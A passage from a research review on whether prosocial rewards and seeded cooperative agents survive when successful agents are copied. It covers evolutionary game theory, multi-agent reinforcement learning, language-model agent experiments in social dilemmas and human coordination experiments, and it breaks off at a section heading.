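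A designer who sets only the prosociality weight α has limited control over r. In Tennant and colleagues' game, raising α switches an agent directly from defecting against everyone to cooperating with everyone, and r is zero in both cases. In a prisoner's dilemma, an intermediate α makes an agent reciprocate only if fear is larger than greed. In Alger and Weibull's example of such a game, an agent with α between 0.2 and 0.4 could get a selfish learner to cooperate, while an agent with α = 0.5 would cooperate regardless of what the learner did, and the learner would exploit it.

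## Selection experiments: whether prosocial rewards survive when successful agents are copied

In the training experiments so far, the designer chose which agents were prosocial, and those agents stayed prosocial. Developers who copy the highest-earning agents and discard the rest are also selecting which rewards survive, even if they don't intend to. Prosocial agents could get a group to cooperate and still disappear, because they earn less than the selfish learners they help.

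### Preferences that spread by payoff

Economists study this problem with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Güth and Yaari introduced in 1992. Each agent acts on a preference that may differ from its payoff in the game, but the payoff determines how common that preference becomes. An agent with α = 0.5 may rate an outcome highly because its partner did well, but only its own payoff affects whether it is copied.

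Whether prosocial rewards survive selection depends largely on whether partners can see an agent's preference. In the stag hunt of Leibo and colleagues (R = 4, S = 0, T = 3, P = 1), an agent with α = 0.5 hunts whatever it expects its partner to do. Suppose that 10% of a large population has α = 0.5, the rest are selfish, and agents meet at random. The selfish agents forage with one another. If they recognise a prosocial partner, they hunt with it, because hunting then gives them 4 instead of 3. If they can't tell partners apart, they forage with everyone. The table also covers the prisoner's dilemma of Tennant and colleagues (R = 3, S = 0, T = 4, P = 1), where an agent with α = 0.5 always cooperates.

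| Game | Can partners see preferences? | Prosocial agents earn | Selfish agents earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Yes | 4 | 1.3 |
| Stag hunt | No | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes or no | 0.3 | 1.3 |

A visible preference helps its holder only in the stag hunt, where a selfish partner gains by cooperating with a known cooperator.

Recognition doesn't have to be perfect. While prosocial agents are rare, selfish ones earn about 1, so a prosocial agent in this stag hunt earns more than they do if partners recognise it in more than a quarter of encounters. In the hunting-and-foraging game, the threshold is three-quarters, even for an agent that always hunts. An agent with α = 0.5 forages in that game if it expects its partner to, so a partner that sees its preference still can't be sure it will hunt. Such an agent can forage like everyone else and earn the same payoff, in which case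 copying would not remove it, but it would not help the group either.

When preferences are hidden and matching is random, selfish and prosocial agents face the same mix of partners. A selfish agent chooses the action with the highest payoff against that mix, so it can't get a lower payoff than a prosocial one. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, describe this as a common conclusion of the literature and cite Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) among others.

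Agents might also fake a preference. In *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020), the abilities to detect and disguise preferences evolve together with the preferences. Faking does little harm in a stag hunt, since a selfish agent that persuades its partner to hunt earns most by hunting too, but faking is more harmful in a prisoner's dilemma, where the selfish agent earns most by defecting.

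### Visible commitment in a prisoner's dilemma

Ao and Wu show how making a commitment to cooperate visible can even speed up the loss of cooperative preferences. In their model, some people get an extra benefit b from mutual cooperation, which makes the prisoner's dilemma a stag hunt for them. The rest are selfish. Preferences are hidden, but people can choose to act through an AI that can only cooperate, and their partners can see this choice.

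In Ao and Wu's example, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and b = 3. Without the AI, conditional cooperators cooperate only if they make up at least half of the population. At 40%, everyone defects and earns 1. With the AI available at the same share, 70% of the conditional cooperators adopt it, and the others cooperate when they meet an adopter. Conditional cooperators then earn 1.31 on average and selfish people earn 2.12. Both groups gain, but selfish people gain more, so their preference spreads.

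The decline stops when the share of conditional cooperators reaches

(P − S) / (R + b − S)

which is 1/6 in the example. At that point nobody uses the cooperating AI, and everyone defects again. If partners can see the choice of AI only half the time, people stop adopting it sooner, and the decline ends at 1/3.

Letting people refuse partners can stop the decline. In one equilibrium, selfish people and conditional cooperators both use the cooperating AI, turn away anyone who doesn't, and earn 3 each. Selfish people still do better in other equilibria, and conditional cooperators don't earn more than them in any equilibrium.

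### Meeting one's own type

Hidden prosocial preferences can spread if their holders meet one another more often than they would by chance. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013) measures this with an index of assortativity, σ. When a type is very rare, σ is the probability that one of its members is matched with another. Under random matching, σ is 0.

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above, a rare cooperator earns 3σ on average and the defectors around it earn about 1, so cooperators spread if σ is above 1/3. In this game the condition is the same however common cooperators are. It is an instance of Hamilton's rule from biology, by which helping spreads if relatedness exceeds the cost to the helper (here 1) divided by the benefit to the recipient (here 3).

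Rare hunters earn more than foragers when σ is above 1/4 in the stag hunt of Leibo and colleagues, and when σ is above 3/4 in the hunting-and-foraging game. Once everyone hunts, rare foragers earn less than hunters at any σ, including 0.

Alger and Weibull then ask which preference would resist every other. Their answer is the moralist from the earlier analysis of thresholds, whose reward is

(1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if the partner acted the same way

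where κ is the degree of morality. They prove that, under certain conditions, selection leads to κ = σ. To see why, suppose that everyone takes action x and a rare newcomer takes action y. The newcomer meets a resident with probability 1 − σ and its own type with probability σ, so its average payoff is

(1 − σ) × payoff of y against x + σ × payoff of y against y

This is what a moralist with κ = σ maximises when it chooses its own action. The residents have therefore chosen the action that would earn a newcomer the most, so a newcomer can at best equal them. At σ = 0 the formula describes a selfish agent.

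Some assortment is common among people. If children copy the values of one parent at random, σ between siblings is 1/2. Alger and Weibull also describe business graduates in classes of 100. If new teaching changes the ethics of 40 students in one class, and half of all business partnerships form between classmates, σ is about 0.2, which is too low to sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma above. Copies of a single AI agent that work only with one another have a σ of 1.

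It isn't settled whether moralists would spread rather than altruists, who care about what others actually receive. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to the theorem and a way to repair it. It also shows that if agents can randomise in equilibrium, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism.

Letting agents choose their own partners does not guarantee that prosocial preferences win either. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) finds that selfish preferences and preferences for the highest joint payoff can both fail. Agents that prefer the highest joint payoff, who resemble those with α = 0.5, may accept a small share of what the pair earns.

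In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) gave each of 64 reinforcement learners a different string of six "genes" and a reward that weighted a partner's payoff by the proportion of genes they shared. In prisoner's dilemmas, the agents learned to cooperate with partners whose similarity was above the ratio of cost to benefit, as Hamilton's rule predicts. In a second experiment, each agent used the same action with every partner, and more agents cooperated when similar agents met more often. The genes never changed, so these experiments show how such rewards affect learning but don't test whether the rewards would survive if successful agents were copied.

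### Evolving the rewards of learning agents

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), a different group from the one that studied gifts, did let rewards change in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*. A population of 50 agents played Cleanup and Harvest in groups of five, with 500 games running at a time.

Each agent's reward was its game payoff plus the output of a reward network, a neural network with two hidden units. In the main version, this network received running totals of all five players' payoffs, with each total fading by 2.5% per step. Depending on its weights, the network could raise or lower an agent's reward when another player did well.

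Each agent used reinforcement learning to improve its policy while its reward network stayed fixed. On a slower timescale, an evolutionary algorithm copied the reward networks of successful agents, with small random changes. Success meant apples collected minus fines, not counting the reward network's output. A new network had 4 million steps of play before it could be replaced, so that its effects on learning had time to appear.

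| How agents met | Reward network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At random | None | Group return of about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| At random | One per agent | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| With similarly cooperative agents | None | No better than the first row |
| With similarly cooperative agents | One per agent | Very high returns |
| At random | One shared by all five players | As good as the fourth row |

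In Harvest, the group gets a return of 400 if everyone picks apples as fast as possible. The best results were about as good as those of the inequity-averse agents that Hughes and colleagues designed by hand.

The result in the second row is what the theory predicts when preferences are hidden and matching is random. An agent whose network makes it clean the river helps apples grow for four others but earns less than they do, so a copy of one of them replaces it.

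For the third and fourth rows, Wang and colleagues ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those with similar ranks. Matching alone had no effect, probably because it affected only later games, while agents learned from rewards within the current game. The matching also depended on measuring cooperation accurately. Wang and colleagues measured it in Cleanup by time spent cleaning, and in Harvest by how far an agent's return fell below the group average. The Harvest measure would also have ranked an agent as cooperative if it was merely bad at finding apples.

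The shared network removed the need for such a measure. The evolutionary algorithm still copied policies according to each agent's own return, but it copied reward networks according to the group's total return. This total is five times the average return of the agents using the network, so selection still depended on what a reward's holders earned, but no player could have a more selfish reward than the rest of its group. In Alger and Weibull's terms, σ was 1, because agents played only with others that used the same reward network.

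The evolved networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, one of the two units had almost no influence, and it was enough for agents to find others' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both units had strong but opposite effects, which Wang and colleagues think may have helped restrain over-harvesting. A version based on players' expected future payoffs did worse and was less stable, because agents first had to learn accurate expectations.

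All the agents had perfect information about one another's payoffs. A developer would also need to control the whole group to give every member the same reward, so the success of the shared network is weak evidence of how a few prosocial agents would fare among selfish strangers.

### How long to wait before copying

A partner that stays long enough to learn can respond to an agent's behaviour without seeing its reward. The agent may still do poorly at first. In the hunting-and-foraging game, an agent that always hunts earns −2 per round until its partner joins in, and 2 per round after that. If the partner takes n rounds to start hunting, the hunter's average payoff exceeds the forager's payoff of 1 only after round 4n, so developers who compared the two before then would discard the hunter.

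McAvoy and colleagues found a similar effect when they let selfish learners compete with learners that aim for both a high total payoff and equal payoffs. Pairs adapted to each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, and then the learning rules that had earned more became more common. The result depended on how many chances to revise their strategies the players had before selection:

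| Learning steps before selection | Which learning rule spreads |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 20 | Selfish learning |
| About 20 to 60 | Whichever is already common enough |
| More than about 60 | The rule with both aims, from any starting share |

When McAvoy and colleagues based selection on payoffs at the end of learning, the rule with both aims took over from a starting share of 0.1%. It also won in stag hunts when selection came late enough. It could not always spread in games where selfish learners already reached the highest average payoff, such as versions of Chicken in which players do best by taking turns. Selfish pairs in those games often divided the payoff unfairly, but this did not lower their average.

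### Which seeded shares last

These results suggest when a designer would have to protect prosocial agents from being replaced. The next table covers the same unconditional cooperators in the three games of Madhushani and colleagues, under the same assumptions as the earlier comparison. Each cell now gives the average payoff of the seeded cooperators, then that of the selfish agents.

| Seeded share | 25% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
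|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 1.0, 2.0 | 1.6, 2.0 | 4.0, 4.0 | 4.0, 4.0 |
| Chicken | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.6, 3.0 | 2.8, 4.0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.8, 2.0 | 1.2, 2.6 | 1.8, 3.4 | 2.4, 4.2 |

In the stag hunt, copying successful agents removes the cooperators if their share is too small to get the selfish agents to hunt. Once the selfish agents hunt, everyone earns the same, so copying no longer favors selfish agents over cooperators. The designer therefore has to protect the cooperators only until then. Their number may later fall by chance, and the selfish agents will keep hunting without them. But with fewer agents that always hunt, the group is less able to recover if enough agents switch to foraging at once.

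In Chicken, seeded cooperators can last if they make up no more than half of the group, but at that level they don't raise total cooperation. A larger share would raise it, but copying successful agents shrinks the share back toward half. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators earn less than selfish agents whatever their share, so the designer must keep replacing them or change which agents meet. The results of Wang and colleagues suggest that Cleanup is much like the prisoner's dilemma in this respect.

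Protection during one stage of training may not last through the next. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models agents that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct, and that are copied only when they choose the action their environment rewards. When the environment rewards only task completion, agents that ignore the rule spread fastest, and agents that learned the rule elsewhere gradually unlearn it. If agents retain all their experience, the time they take to unlearn the rule grows in proportion to how thoroughly they had learned it. Agents with limited memory lose it more easily.

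## Experiments with language-model agents

A language model is a neural network trained to produce text, and a program can turn that text into moves in a game. In most experiments with language-model agents, the researcher describes a social preference in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it acts. The agent also reads a record of earlier rounds before choosing its next move. Its network doesn't change during the game, so losses appear in the record but don't train the agent to avoid the actions that led to them.

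An agent told to be selfish may never find the action that gives it the most reward, so it is not a selfish learner. An agent told to be altruistic isn't strictly a prosocial-reward agent either. Both also start with tendencies from earlier training.

### What models do before anyone assigns a preference

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, measured these habits in a game about a shared risk. Six copies of a model each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 of them in each of ten rounds. If the group's total falls short of 120, then with probability p everyone loses the units they kept. Nobody contributing is always a stable outcome. When p is above 1/2, each player contributing 20 is also stable and is better for everyone, so the game resembles a stag hunt. When p is 0, a contribution reduces the giver's payoff and helps nobody.

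The table gives average contributions per player. In the last three columns, the prompt states that only the player's own final cash payoff matters.

| Model | No risk | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
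| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Four of the five models contributed when there was no risk, which neither selfishness nor concern for others can explain. Even with the selfish goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and a fair share at high risk. When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly identified which choice paid more at each level of risk, but this hardly affected what they contributed, so ignorance of the payoffs doesn't fully explain their behavior.

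Models also differ in how they weigh their own interests against the group's. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (Li, Jia and Zhao, 2025) placed 225 agents in nine neighbourhoods with 50 places each. Residents are most satisfied when their neighbourhood is half full, and their satisfaction falls faster below that level than above it. An agent that moves from a neighbourhood of 30 to one of 20 lowers its own satisfaction from 0.90 to 0.84 but raises the total by about 1.3. The prompt told agents to consider both their own satisfaction and the total, and let them decide how to weight each.

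More than half of the moves by Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 raised the total without benefiting the agent that moved. Almost none of the moves by o1-mini and o3-mini did, and 55% of o3-mini's moves lowered the total without hurting the agent that moved. The Gemini and DeepSeek groups reached the best possible total, while the o1-mini and o3-mini groups stopped at about 86% of it. Some of the percentages may rest on very few moves (Gemini's are consistent with a total of only 13), and a model could also look more altruistic because it calculates better. A public message board changed some models' behavior considerably, with the share of altruistic moves by Qwen2.5-7B rising from zero to 23%.

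### Altruistic and selfish villagers at a lake

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of language-model agents that were all altruistic, half altruistic and half selfish, or all selfish. The agents play ten villagers who fish from a lake that holds up to 300 fish. A villager's catch is proportional to its effort and to the number of fish left. Each villager must eat a fixed amount per round and dies if its savings fall below zero. Villagers can punish one another, see how others have fared, and vote on a rule for the community. A group survives until the fish stock collapses or the first villager dies.

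Gupta and colleagues first simulated villagers who follow simple rules and copy those with higher payoffs. Altruists began with an effort between 0.2 and 0.5, and selfish villagers between 0.7 and 1. Over 100 runs per condition, altruistic groups lasted longest in a harsh environment, where fish regrow slowly. In a rich environment, mixed groups did best. Altruists there sometimes caught too little to live on, while villagers in mixed groups had a wider range of behaviour to copy. The two types may also have differed in how often they punished. The paper's text describes altruists as punishing more often, but its parameter table lists a probability of at most 10% for them and 40–50% for selfish villagers.

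In the language-model version, each villager received a one-line strategy such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". The prompts did not include a formula for payoffs or regrowth. Gupta and colleagues tested seven models, with ten runs per condition and a limit of 50 rounds.

| Environment | Models | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh | Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o | Altruistic groups last longer |
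| Harsh | Smaller models | Early collapse, whatever the mix |
| Rich | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o | About 30 rounds, whatever the mix |
| Rich | DeepSeek-R1 | Often reaches the limit of 50 rounds, especially from a selfish start |
| Rich | Smaller models | Selfish groups last longer, and altruistic groups sometimes starve |

Mixed groups had no consistent advantage. The choice of model mattered much more than the mix of villagers. In the rich environment, the model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival time and the mix for 2%.

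The starvation among the altruists suggests that altruistic prompts and prosocial rewards can work differently. Most of the altruistic lines call for restraint, so a villager can follow its instructions while its neighbours go hungry. An agent whose reward included its neighbours' payoffs would lose reward as they starved, so it would have a reason to support a higher catch.

Voting on shared rules did more to help groups last than social learning, in which villagers saw how others had fared. In tests with three of the models, groups lasted 21 rounds on average across all versions of the game. They averaged 16 rounds with neither voting nor social learning, 18 with social learning alone, and 27 with voting alone. All-selfish groups averaged 38 rounds with voting alone. Social learning may have helped less because selfish villagers copied whoever had recently caught the most.

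Selfish instructions can also lead to bad outcomes for the agents that follow them. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, gave four copies of a model a shared energy reserve and told each to protect its own supply. Together they needed 11 kWh per round from the reserve. The agents preserved the reserve when it could regrow by at least that much, but when it could regrow by at most 9.2 kWh, they emptied it within 24 rounds in 29 of 30 runs.

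Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that self-interested players would have preserved the reserve if they had valued each round at 95% of the one before. The agents' failure to preserve it therefore looks more like short-sightedness than selfishness, and equally short-sighted altruists might not have prevented it. Every group had four identical agents, so the experiment provides an all-selfish baseline but doesn't test the effects of group size or composition.

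### Adding generous agents to a group

*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) varied the share of seeded cooperators directly. Groups of ten played a public-goods game for ten rounds, with zero, one or two unconditional cooperators that always gave everything they had. The game tripled contributions and divided them equally, so players got back only 0.3 tokens for each token they gave. The other agents ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3, across 108 sessions.

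Without cooperators, the other agents at first gave about 55% of their wealth and then gave less. The table shows the trend Hu and colleagues estimated for their baseline setting.

| Seeded share | Change in the other agents' giving per round |
|---|---|
| 0% | −3.1 percentage points |
| 10% | −0.2 percentage points |
| 20% | +1.2 percentage points |

Showing agents what each individual had given, instead of the group average, helped about as much as one unconditional cooperator.

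A selfish best responder would give nothing in this game, however many cooperators there were. The language-model agents seem to have followed others' example instead of maximizing their own payoffs. Hu and colleagues argue that they were still free-riding, because with more cooperators they gave less relative to what they expected the group to give. Adding cooperators may create some of this gap by raising the group's average, even if the ordinary agents are no less generous. For example, if eight ordinary agents give 50% and two cooperators give 100%, each ordinary agent's partners give 61% on average.

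The effect did not carry over to new partners. In a final one-off game with nine strangers, agents that had played with cooperators gave no more overall than those that had not. GPT-4.1 did give more if it had played with two cooperators and everyone's contributions had been public.

Generous partners had the opposite effect in the game of Huynh and colleagues, where a group needs only 120 units to reach its target. As the number of Grok agents in a group of six rose from one to five, most of the other models contributed less. GPT-5.6 Luna gave 10.5 units when grouped with five Grok agents, about half its usual amount. In this game, unlike the public-goods game, which has no target, further contributions are wasted once the group is sure to reach its target, so one agent's generosity replaces another's.

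A target also makes a group vulnerable to a single unreliable member. Six Gemini agents gave almost exactly 120 units and always succeeded. When a Qwen agent, which usually skipped the last round, replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude or Grok agents contributed more than they needed to, so they could make up the shortfall. One Grok agent was enough for a group with five Qwen agents to succeed in most games.

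### Selection among written strategies

Asking a model for a move in every round is slow and expensive. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), Willis, Du and colleagues, who also estimated the self-interest level of shared-resource games, instead asked models to write complete strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. For each style of prompt, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, which GPT-4o then turned into code.

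Populations of 12 agents then competed under the Moran process described earlier until only one type was left. Before each replacement, every agent played a 1,000-round match against every other agent, drawing a new strategy of its type for each match. The table cells give the percentages of 100 runs that ended with all agents aggressive, cooperative or neutral, in that order.

| Strategies | Start: 4 of each type | Start: 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral |
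|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 14, 53, 33 | 66, 19, 17 |
| GPT-4o, revised after self-criticism | 19, 48, 33 | 49, 30, 21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, simple prompt | 4, 49, 47 | 36, 24, 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, revised after self-criticism | 16, 51, 33 | 50, 22, 28 |
| Expected if no type had an advantage | 33, 33, 33 | 67, 17, 17 |

(The published figures for GPT-4o's simple prompt and mostly aggressive start add up to 102%.)

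Aggression did worse than chance in nearly every case, but it still won about half of the runs that it began with a large majority. The payoffs for GPT-4o's simple prompt show why the starting mix matters. Two cooperative strategies earn 3.00 each per round, and two aggressive ones earn 1.81 each. When the types meet, the aggressive strategy earns 2.09 and the cooperative one 1.55. This is a stag hunt between whole strategies, with a p* of about 0.22. In a population of 12 with eight aggressive agents, all three types earn almost the same total, so aggression wins about as often as by chance.

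The cooperative strategies did well partly because their cooperation was conditional, with most playing something close to tit-for-tat. The neutral strategies played in much the same way, so they were again cooperative in practice. When Willis and colleagues reversed 10% of moves at random, aggressive strategies usually won more often. With Claude's revised strategies and a balanced start, for example, their share of wins rose from 16% to 37%. One possible reason is that random errors make deliberate exploitation harder to recognise.

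#### Hundreds of agents

Copying a partner's last move is harder in a large group, where an agent may see only how many others cooperated. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested such groups in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, using strategies that models had written under "Collective" or "Selfish" instructions. Groups had 4, 16, 64 or 256 members, and the share with Collective strategies ranged from none to all.

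In a public-goods game, groups using strategies by Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 Mini did much worse once the Collective share fell to around 40%. In a game where half the group must contribute to prevent a disaster, groups needed a Collective share of about 40% with Claude's strategies, 45% with GPT's and 50% with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's. Larger groups with a Selfish majority did worse in this game.

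The 40% threshold in the public-goods game seems to mark where prosocial agents stop contributing, not where selfish agents begin to follow. Collective strategies typically stopped contributing if too few others contributed, while Selfish strategies by Claude and GPT cooperated after fewer than 10% of the possible histories, on average. Even a high Collective share didn't guarantee success. In a shared-resource game, groups of 64 agents with only Gemini's Collective strategies reached just 50% of the possible range of welfare.

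Willis, Zhao and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could copy the model and instructions of a user with a higher payoff. The table gives averages after 2,000 generations. Welfare is on a scale from 0% (the worst possible outcome) to 100% (the best).

| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
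| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Disaster prevention | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis, Zhao and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to chance. A group of four sometimes consists entirely of Collective agents, which then earn a lot and attract imitators. In the public-goods game, group size also changes the incentive. Contributors get back half of each unit they contribute in a group of four, but only 3% in a group of 64.

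Increasing the population can have the opposite effect if group size stays the same. In a single group of six, whoever contributes least earns the most, and Huynh and colleagues calculated that selection would favour Qwen. At a risk of 90%, groups selected this way would reach the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if models were chosen at random. When 30 agents formed random groups of six, selection favoured Gemini's even split at moderate and high risk, because agents also compared themselves with members of failed groups. Huynh and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Celiktemel et al. in which prompts evolved towards defection when selection acted on individuals, but stayed prosocial when it acted on groups.

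### Prompted and trained preferences

Prompts can reliably change the direction of a model's behaviour. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the SVO scores of people who had played a two-player game. The players took turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game and keep three-quarters of a growing sum. Models given more prosocial scores generally ended the game later, as people with such scores did. The scores reduced the average gap between model and human choices by 25% in one version of the game and 36% in another. In the first version, however, a player choosing at random still resembled people more closely than six of the eight models did.

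When Saponara and colleagues measured the models' own SVO, the result depended on the prompt's wording and the order of the options. A model can therefore act out a preference without having a stable one. Agents may also stop following a prompted preference when it conflicts with their own payoff. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reports that agents in morally framed dilemmas often failed to behave morally when doing so reduced their payoff.

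Training changes the network itself, so its effects can last beyond a single prompt. In *MoralReason* (2025), reinforcement learning raised a model's score for utilitarian reasoning from about 0.21 to 0.96 on unfamiliar written dilemmas that involved no other players. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) is closer to the games discussed here. It describes training GPT-4o to choose as a selfish player or one of Alger and Weibull's moralists would in a prisoner's dilemma, using examples of those choices instead of rewards.

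Other researchers train language models by having them play games. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a model's reward is its game payoff plus 0.5 times a moral score, given either for its actions or for its reasoning. Both scores differ from α, which rewards an agent for what its partner actually earns. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a training method that accounts for how other agents learn, and reports that models learned to cooperate strategically. Training can also have unintended lasting effects. For example, the model that Zarov and colleagues trained on team rewards became less willing to choose stag in a new game.

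No published experiment yet seems to have varied the number of language models trained with prosocial rewards in a group of selfishly trained ones. Experiments with prompted agents are an inexpensive way to look for fragile groups, such as those that only just meet a target, but they probably understate how much selfish learners would exploit cooperators. Huynh and colleagues paired each model with five partners that always contributed the maximum and reached the target without help. A selfish player should then give nothing, but the models gave between 4.5 and 33 units on average. A selfish learner trained with the same partners would have many chances to discover that it earns more by giving nothing. For the same reason, Hu and colleagues' finding that one or two cooperators in ten sustained giving does not show how many would sustain it among selfish learners.

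## Experiments with human groups

Groups of people can also get stuck in a poor equilibrium. Some experimenters have tried to remedy this by making people care more about their partners, and others by planting cooperators in the group. Unlike selfish learners, many people cooperate when others do, even if it costs them money.

### Falling to the lowest effort

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known case of people getting stuck in a worse equilibrium. In its weakest-link game, each person chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned 0.6, plus 0.2 times the group's lowest effort, minus 0.1 times their own effort. Each person earned 1.3 if everyone chose 7, and 0.7 if everyone chose 1.

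In groups of 14 to 16, most people had dropped to an effort of 1, the lowest level, after ten rounds. Pairs playing for the same payoffs converged on 7, the highest level, and so did large groups when effort cost nothing.

As in the earlier weakest-link example, raising effort by one level increases a player's expected payoff if the chance that everyone else matches it is above 50%. A pair is therefore on the borderline, with p* = 1/2. In a group of 15 whose members choose independently, each of the other 14 must reach the higher level with probability above 95%. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, likewise attributes the results to people's uncertainty about one another's choices. Learning agents have had similar trouble in weakest-link groups of five.

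### Strengthening group identity

Chen and Chen (2011), in *The Potential of Social Identity for Equilibrium Selection*, tested whether people who care more about their partners settle on a higher effort. Their 216 subjects, nearly all students, played in pairs for 50 rounds, with a new partner drawn at random each time. Each person chose an effort between 110 and 170 and earned

payoff = lower of the two efforts − 0.75 × own effort

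Two people who both choose 170 earn 42.5 each, and two who both choose 110 earn 27.5.

Chen and Chen based their prediction on the game's potential function, a single quantity that rises whenever a player makes a change that benefits that player. Several simple learning rules lead towards its maximum. If both players put a weight α on their partner's payoff and both raise their effort by 1, the potential changes by

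1 − 0.75 × 2 × (1 − α)

This is positive when α is above 1/3, so people should converge on the highest effort in that case and on the lowest otherwise. The threshold belief gives the same answer, because it is 0.75 × (1 − α), as in the hunting-and-foraging game, and falls below 1/2 when α is above 1/3.

To vary α, Chen and Chen divided people into a red and a green group. In the weaker treatment, members shared only a colour. In the stronger one, they also used an online chat to discuss which of two artists had painted a pair of pictures. Each person then played only with members of their own group or only with members of the other group. Control subjects were not assigned to groups.

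| Treatment | Partners | Average effort compared with controls | Estimated α in each of three sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | Own group | +9, not significant | 0.23, 0.45, 0.84 |
| Colour only | Other group | +11, not significant | 0.32, 0.81, 0.82 |
| Colour and chat | Own group | +24 | 0.70, 0.80, 1.00 |
| Colour and chat | Other group | 0 | 0.09, 0.22, 0.94 |

Only people who had chatted with their own group and then played with its members chose significantly higher effort. Effort converged towards 170 in all three of their sessions. The treatments hardly differed in the first round, so the gap developed as people learned.

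The result supports the prediction, but the estimates of α are weak evidence that concern for partners caused it. Chen and Chen fitted α to the same effort choices it was meant to explain. One control session had an estimate of 0.87 without any group identity, and an α of 1.00 would mean that people ignored their own earnings. Chatting may also have made people more confident that their partners would choose a high effort. People who played within their own group also had only five possible partners, compared with 11 in the control sessions.

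Separate evidence indicates that group identity changes preferences. In *Group Identity and Social Preferences*, Chen and Li (2008) found that people showed 47% more concern for a partner who earned less than they did, and 93% less envy of one who earned more, when the partner belonged to their own group rather than another.

Everyone in a session received the same treatment, so the experiment doesn't show how many caring people a group needs. It also provides little evidence about large groups. By Chen and Chen's formula, α would have to exceed about 0.87 in the 15-person version of van Huyck and colleagues' game, which means each person would have to value a dollar for any other member almost half as much as a dollar of their own.

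### Planted contributors in a network

Experimenters have directly varied the number of cooperators in public-goods games. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) arranged 24 players in a network where each had five neighbours. In each of ten rounds, players received 10 points and chose how many to contribute. Each contributed point returned 0.4 points to the contributor and gave 0.4 to each neighbour, so a selfish player would contribute nothing.

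Suri and Watts replaced four of the 24 players (17%) with computer players that always contributed all 10 points, and did not tell the other 20. In most of the networks, each person had exactly one computer player as a neighbour. The 20 people contributed more than people in networks without computer players. When the computer players contributed nothing instead, people contributed less, and the two effects were about equally strong.

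Depending on the network, each extra point from the computer players raised the 20 people's combined contributions by 0.8 to 1.4 points. At a ratio of 1, a person's contribution rises by just over half as much as their neighbours' average contribution, so people were only partly copying their neighbours.

In another set of experiments, Suri and Watts placed the four unconditional cooperators in two adjacent pairs, so some people had two as neighbours and others had none. People with two such neighbours contributed more than people in networks without unconditional cooperators, but less than people with one such neighbour. Suri and Watts interpret this to mean that people want others to contribute first, but are tempted to free-ride if others contribute a lot.

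People two steps away from an unconditional cooperator gave no more than usual. This could be because people only partly copy their neighbours. If people raise their contributions by half of any rise in their neighbours' average, an extra point from one neighbour raises a person's own contribution by about 0.1 points and the next person's by about 0.01, which would be very hard to detect. Suri and Watts expect influence to travel further in coordination games, where a player has a clear incentive to match a neighbour's action. In a stag hunt, one more hunting neighbour can make a selfish player switch completely, which can then make the next player switch too.

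### One steady contributor in a group of four

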